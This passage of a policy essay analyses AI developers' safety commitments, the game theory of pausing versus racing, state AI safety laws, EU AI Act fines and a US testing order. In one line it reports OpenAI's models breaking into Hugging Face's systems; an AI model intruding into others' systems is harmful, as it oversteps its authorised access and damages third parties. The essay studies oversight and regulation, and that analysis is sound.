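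- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company must also keep its models from breaking into other people's systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
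- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord allows for these measures to become law later, but it creates no new legal requirements, sets no penalty for breaking it and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Amodei called it only "a start". According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

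This outcome is awkward for developers who say they would slow down if their rivals did. Less than three weeks after endorsing a slower pace, they promised audits but made no commitment about speed. It wasn't a fair test, though, because Trump was telling the companies to police themselves and had vowed that day not to stifle AI, and no Chinese developer took part. Still, the companies made the kind of joint promise that both the economic models and the environmental record would lead us to expect, one that barely affects their positions in the race.

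### Would rivals follow?

Developers who argue against pausing alone assume that their rivals would keep going. Rivals have strong reasons to do so, since leads are short and many customers already buy from two developers. International agreement also looks distant. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

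Competition with China is a much better argument against a long pause than a short one. The best open models, many of them Chinese, are a few months behind the best closed ones, so they could catch up during a year's pause but probably not during six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei himself argues the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

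In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do. If that is right, no developer would slow down even if it knew that all the others would. But Anthropic says it expects it would slow down in that case, which describes what economists call an assurance game instead.

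Suppose Larch and Alder each choose whether to slow down. Larch's payoffs in the two games could be:

| | Alder slows down | Alder races |
|---|---|---|
| **Larch slows down (either game)** | 8 | 1 |
| **Larch races (prisoner's dilemma)** | 10 | 4 |
| **Larch races (assurance game)** | 6 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Larch always does better by racing. In the assurance game, it should slow down if it is at least 60% sure that Alder will too. If there are three rivals and any one of them could spoil the agreement by racing, Larch has to be about 84% sure that each will slow down. Better monitoring could therefore be enough to stop an assurance game from becoming a race, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would help only if someone could also punish developers that cheat.

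Anthropic describes itself as a player in an assurance game, willing to slow down if its rivals do. But when it warns that the incentive to cheat is "enormous", it describes those rivals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, who would cheat even if others slowed down. OpenAI's staff and leaders have said similar things about competitive pressure. If all of them are sincere, each is too pessimistic about the others. But outsiders can't tell a sincere developer from one that would cheat, because both would sign the same statements.

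### Critics who say firms could slow down now

Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all say that AI is very dangerous and continue to build it. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked what prevents these four from agreeing to limit it. She argued that coordination might be out of reach for an ordinary person but should be fairly tractable for them.

Five legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California agree that companies needn't wait for governments. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked developers to negotiate a common pace immediately and let independent third parties verify it. They still wanted government action, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for it.

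The developers' best answer is competition law. An agreement on how fast to improve their products would look much more like a cartel than an agreement on how to test them would, and Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. That is a good reason not to sign a private pact now, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing the exact conditions under which it would slow down, including which rivals would have to join and what proof it would accept. Anthropic began to make such an offer in its June statement, but didn't give enough detail for anyone to accept it.

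The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a step the leading developer could take alone. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced in June, he argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access. Howard thought this would stop the frontier from advancing. It might not, because a rival could use the model to build a better one, though the rule would then apply to that rival. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down. He was objecting that Anthropic said it feared self-improving AI while using its own best model for frontier research. Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait, which is a very mild version of his rule.

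### What one developer's pause would achieve

Pausing alone would also do little good if a company contributed little to the danger. But in Gan's model, restraint by one of three equal labs still brings a little over a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

Suppose Larch and two rivals each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one of them does is 27%. If Larch stops for the year, it falls to 19%. Larch's pause would increase the overall risk only if it made the two rivals so much more reckless that each one's risk rose to nearly 15%.

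The margin is narrower if Larch is more careful than its rivals. If its own risk is 4% and its rivals' is still 10%, the total is 22%, and a pause by Larch again lowers it to 19%. A rise in each rival's risk from 10% to 12% would now cancel the benefit. The case against a lone pause is therefore strongest for the most careful developer, and every developer may believe that it is the most careful, though at most one can be right.

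A pause by one developer also works better against some dangers than others. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the danger came from OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI paused training and, Nolan reports, locked the unreleased model away from researchers. Both steps were useful whatever OpenAI's rivals did. A pause achieves much less if the danger comes from an ability that several developers' models are about to gain, such as helping novices make weapons.

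### The race to the top

Anthropic also says it does more good by staying near the front than by stopping. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". A successful company shows that careful practices are affordable, and its rivals copy them because recruits, customers and journalists start asking for them. A company that pauses and falls behind would lose some of this influence.

Rivals do copy Anthropic. It published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. But the frameworks spread partly because governments asked companies for them at the Seoul summit. Recruits may also exaggerate how much a practice matters to them, because, as Mowshowitz points out, people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for. That could mislead the companies they turn down.

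The spread of frameworks is also evidence that a company can influence its rivals without being ahead of them. Anthropic had fewer business customers than OpenAI until April 2026, so it was behind when it introduced its most widely copied practice. Amodei admits that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz's main objection is that by racing, Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. He also thinks that even Anthropic's own standards are far too low.

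This makes it hard for a market leader to use every part of the argument at once. If Anthropic can change its rivals' behavior by setting an example, it probably also affects their speed, and its contribution to the race isn't small. It could reply that rivals copy its safety practices more readily than its speed, but the examples so far suggest that they mainly copy practices that require little sacrifice. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators, but gave them less access. Competition can also lower standards. Anthropic relaxed its data-retention rule after customers objected and OpenAI offered an alternative.

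The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that concern for safety will ever outweigh business interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The claim that all the proposals benefit Anthropic goes too far, because embedded evaluators have already published findings that embarrass the company, and a speed limit would restrict its research as well as everyone else's. But a common limit would also protect the leading developer from being overtaken, and Anthropic did go public in November, which gave it many more shareholders who want growth.

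Anthropic announced its six-week delay eleven days after the listing. If OpenAI or Google also slows down before Anthropic resumes training, that will be some evidence that rivals copy restraint even when it is expensive. If they use the time to get ahead, Anthropic will have a better excuse for not delaying again.

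## Which commitments the law now holds in place

Some safety promises have had legal force since January 2026. Three American states have passed laws that require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the European Union can now fine developers that neglect severe risks. These laws increase both the penalty for breaking a promise and the chance of getting caught. But no law required Anthropic's six-week delay, and none stops OpenAI or Google from using those weeks to get ahead.

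### Three state laws

California enacted the first of the three, SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a very large model. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. Larch would now break the law, as well as a voluntary commitment, if it ignored its own framework.

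The company still decides most of what the framework contains. It has to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights, but it could comply by describing a weak approach and following it. The bill is "very light-touch", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

SB 53 is stricter about disclosure. The company must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days. It may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework, or punish safety staff who report violations to the authorities.

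The law penalizes a company for violating its own framework, but the company may rewrite that framework at any time without advance notice. It only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Larch decided on June 1 that it no longer wanted to wait for its security work, it could delete that condition the same day, release the model on June 2 and explain the change by July 1.

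New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, removed that ban and replaced the whole text with one much closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new version is slightly stricter than SB 53 because it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets higher fines for repeat violations. A new state office can also add reporting rules.

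Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its law adds an annual independent audit. Both the audits and the duty to have a framework begin in January 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the company, and must receive the same fee whatever it finds. These rules remove some of the incentives that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat, although the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework is any good. The certification of chemical companies had a similar limit and didn't noticeably reduce their pollution.

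### The European rules

The EU's AI Act regulates safety more directly. Article 55 requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. Companies can sign it or show that they comply with Article 55 in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta declined.

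Signatories promise to follow a safety framework and to send each new version to the EU's AI Office with an explanation of the changes. They also promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. This is a conditional pause with some legal backing, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Article 93 also lets it restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until at least December 2027 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*), but the rules for general-purpose models went ahead.

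| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties apply from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| **Publishing** | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | Framework, model reports and audits | Mostly reports to the regulator |
| **Evaluations** | Company describes its approach and summarizes results | Same as California | Same as California | Required |
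| **Misuse safeguards** | Company describes its approach | Same as California | Same as California | Company must reduce severe risks |
| **Weight security** | Company describes its approach | Same as California | Same as California | Required |
| **Conditional pause** | None | None | None | In the code, on the company's own criteria |
| **Must it follow its framework?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signatories promise to |
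| **May it rewrite the framework?** | Yes, with reasons within 30 days | Yes, with reasons within 30 days | Yes, with reasons within 30 days | Yes, with reasons to the AI Office |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

### Eight minutes of sales

Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of those sales. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but even the higher fine would have equaled only about 78 minutes of sales.

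A $1 million fine is big enough to protect the cheapest promises, such as publishing a simple framework, because the fine exceeds what a developer would save by not publishing. But an efficient misuse filter could have cost Anthropic up to $15 million in a single quarter, and an eight-week delay costs Larch $25 million if it waits alone. California would have to prove 25 separate violations for its fines to match the cost of that delay. New York would have to prove nine, because each fine after the first is three times as large. The penalty sections of both laws don't say whether releasing a model too early counts as one violation or as one for every day it is on sale. Counting each day could make the total fine much larger.

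European fines are much larger. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine, at 3% of revenue, would be $1.5 billion. By the earlier estimate, a month without its best model would cost the company at most $600 million in sales, so the maximum fine could outweigh a delay of two months. But a developer would discount the fine for the chance of escaping it. At a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the expected penalty is $150 million, roughly the sales lost in a week's delay.

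### What the fines leave out

An order to stop selling a model would cost a developer far more than any of the state fines. When the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, the company may have lost $320 million in sales, or 320 times California's maximum fine. The state laws' penalty sections mention only fines for breaking a framework. A prosecutor might still seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop something) under a general law against unfair business practices, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

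Developers also risk private lawsuits, although these state laws don't let ordinary citizens sue a developer for ignoring its framework. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that whistleblowers in California can sue over retaliation. After an accident, victims' lawyers could use a developer's violation of its framework as evidence of negligence. Anthropic's shareholders might sue if the company told them it was following its framework when it wasn't.

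Steptoe also warns of lost goodwill. An attorney general's case would probably do more damage than a critic's complaint, because banks and government agencies have to justify their choice of suppliers. Losing one large contract could easily cost a developer more than the fine.

The fines are small, so the laws may do more to expose broken promises about security and internal testing than to punish them. Outsiders could rarely tell, for example, how well developers were protecting their model weights. An employee who knows that the company has ignored its security rules now has legal protection for reporting it, and from 2028 an auditor will also check whether the company follows them.

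### A voluntary test that may not be voluntary

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instead told federal agencies to design a voluntary testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide which models are good enough at hacking to need special attention. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorize compulsory licensing.

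Fear of slowing the industry may have helped shorten the review. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, says that a May draft of the order allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that Trump refused to sign an earlier version because he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China and other countries.

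The administration finished the framework in August but still had not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In October, the public still didn't know which models the framework covers or who is allowed to read it (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

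Critics from different political camps say the result amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument in June, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the system was arbitrary and acted only after a release.

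The two June cases show that developers can't safely ignore the government. But both came before the framework existed, and the government used export controls against Fable, so they are better evidence of what might happen to a developer that refuses a test than of how the tests work. A normal licensing system would also tell companies what they must do to pass.

If a developer could lose its product by refusing a test, a promise to let the government test models before release should be very hard to abandon. Waiting for the test would also do little harm to the developer's competitive position if every rival had to wait too. But Larch can't tell from a secret framework whether Alder is also waiting. The order's tests also cover hacking, but not biological weapons or the automation of AI research.

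### Bills that would go further

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development. None of these is law, and each would need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

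### Does enforcement discourage ambitious promises?

The state laws can penalize a company for having promised more than its rivals. Suppose one developer, Larch, says in its framework that it will hold back a dangerous model until its security is ready, while a rival, Alder, says it "may consider" doing so. If both release equally dangerous models without that security, only Larch has broken its framework and can be fined for it. Larch therefore has a legal reason to adopt Alder's weaker wording.

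The fine alone is a weak reason to take that advice. If Larch expects a one-in-five chance of paying California's maximum fine of $1 million, the promise has an expected cost of $200,000. Lawsuits and lost contracts are a better reason, and lawyers may be especially wary of them because their cost is hard to predict.

There is some evidence of this caution, but it is hard to interpret. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it continued to treat as voluntary. Two months later, it removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. The timing is consistent with such caution, but if only the compliance framework is enforceable, keeping the promise would not have exposed Anthropic to a fine. However, California defines a framework so broadly that a prosecutor might argue the law covers both documents.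 Vague wording was also common before any of these laws took effect, so the laws can't be its main cause.

Laws that are easy to comply with could also weaken costly promises by satisfying legislators and so removing the threat of stricter rules. So far, legislators don't seem satisfied. Three states passed laws within ten months, the last of which added an audit requirement, and members of Congress have since proposed much stricter rules.

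Defenders of a legal minimum reply that it stops careless rivals from undercutting careful firms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and a national standard would help explain why. Both companies already publish frameworks, and the law requires their large competitors to do the same.

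The minimum could also rise. Frameworks must describe how the company incorporates the industry's agreed best practices, so standards that developers write under the White House accord could gain some legal weight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation. But the state laws don't require companies to adopt such standards, and developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't need a framework.

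Common rules do protect careful firms, as the defenders say, but the state laws mostly require measures so cheap that a rival gained little by skipping them. A common rule on delays would help Larch far more, cutting the cost of its eight-week wait from $25 million to $10 million, but no state law makes its rivals wait.
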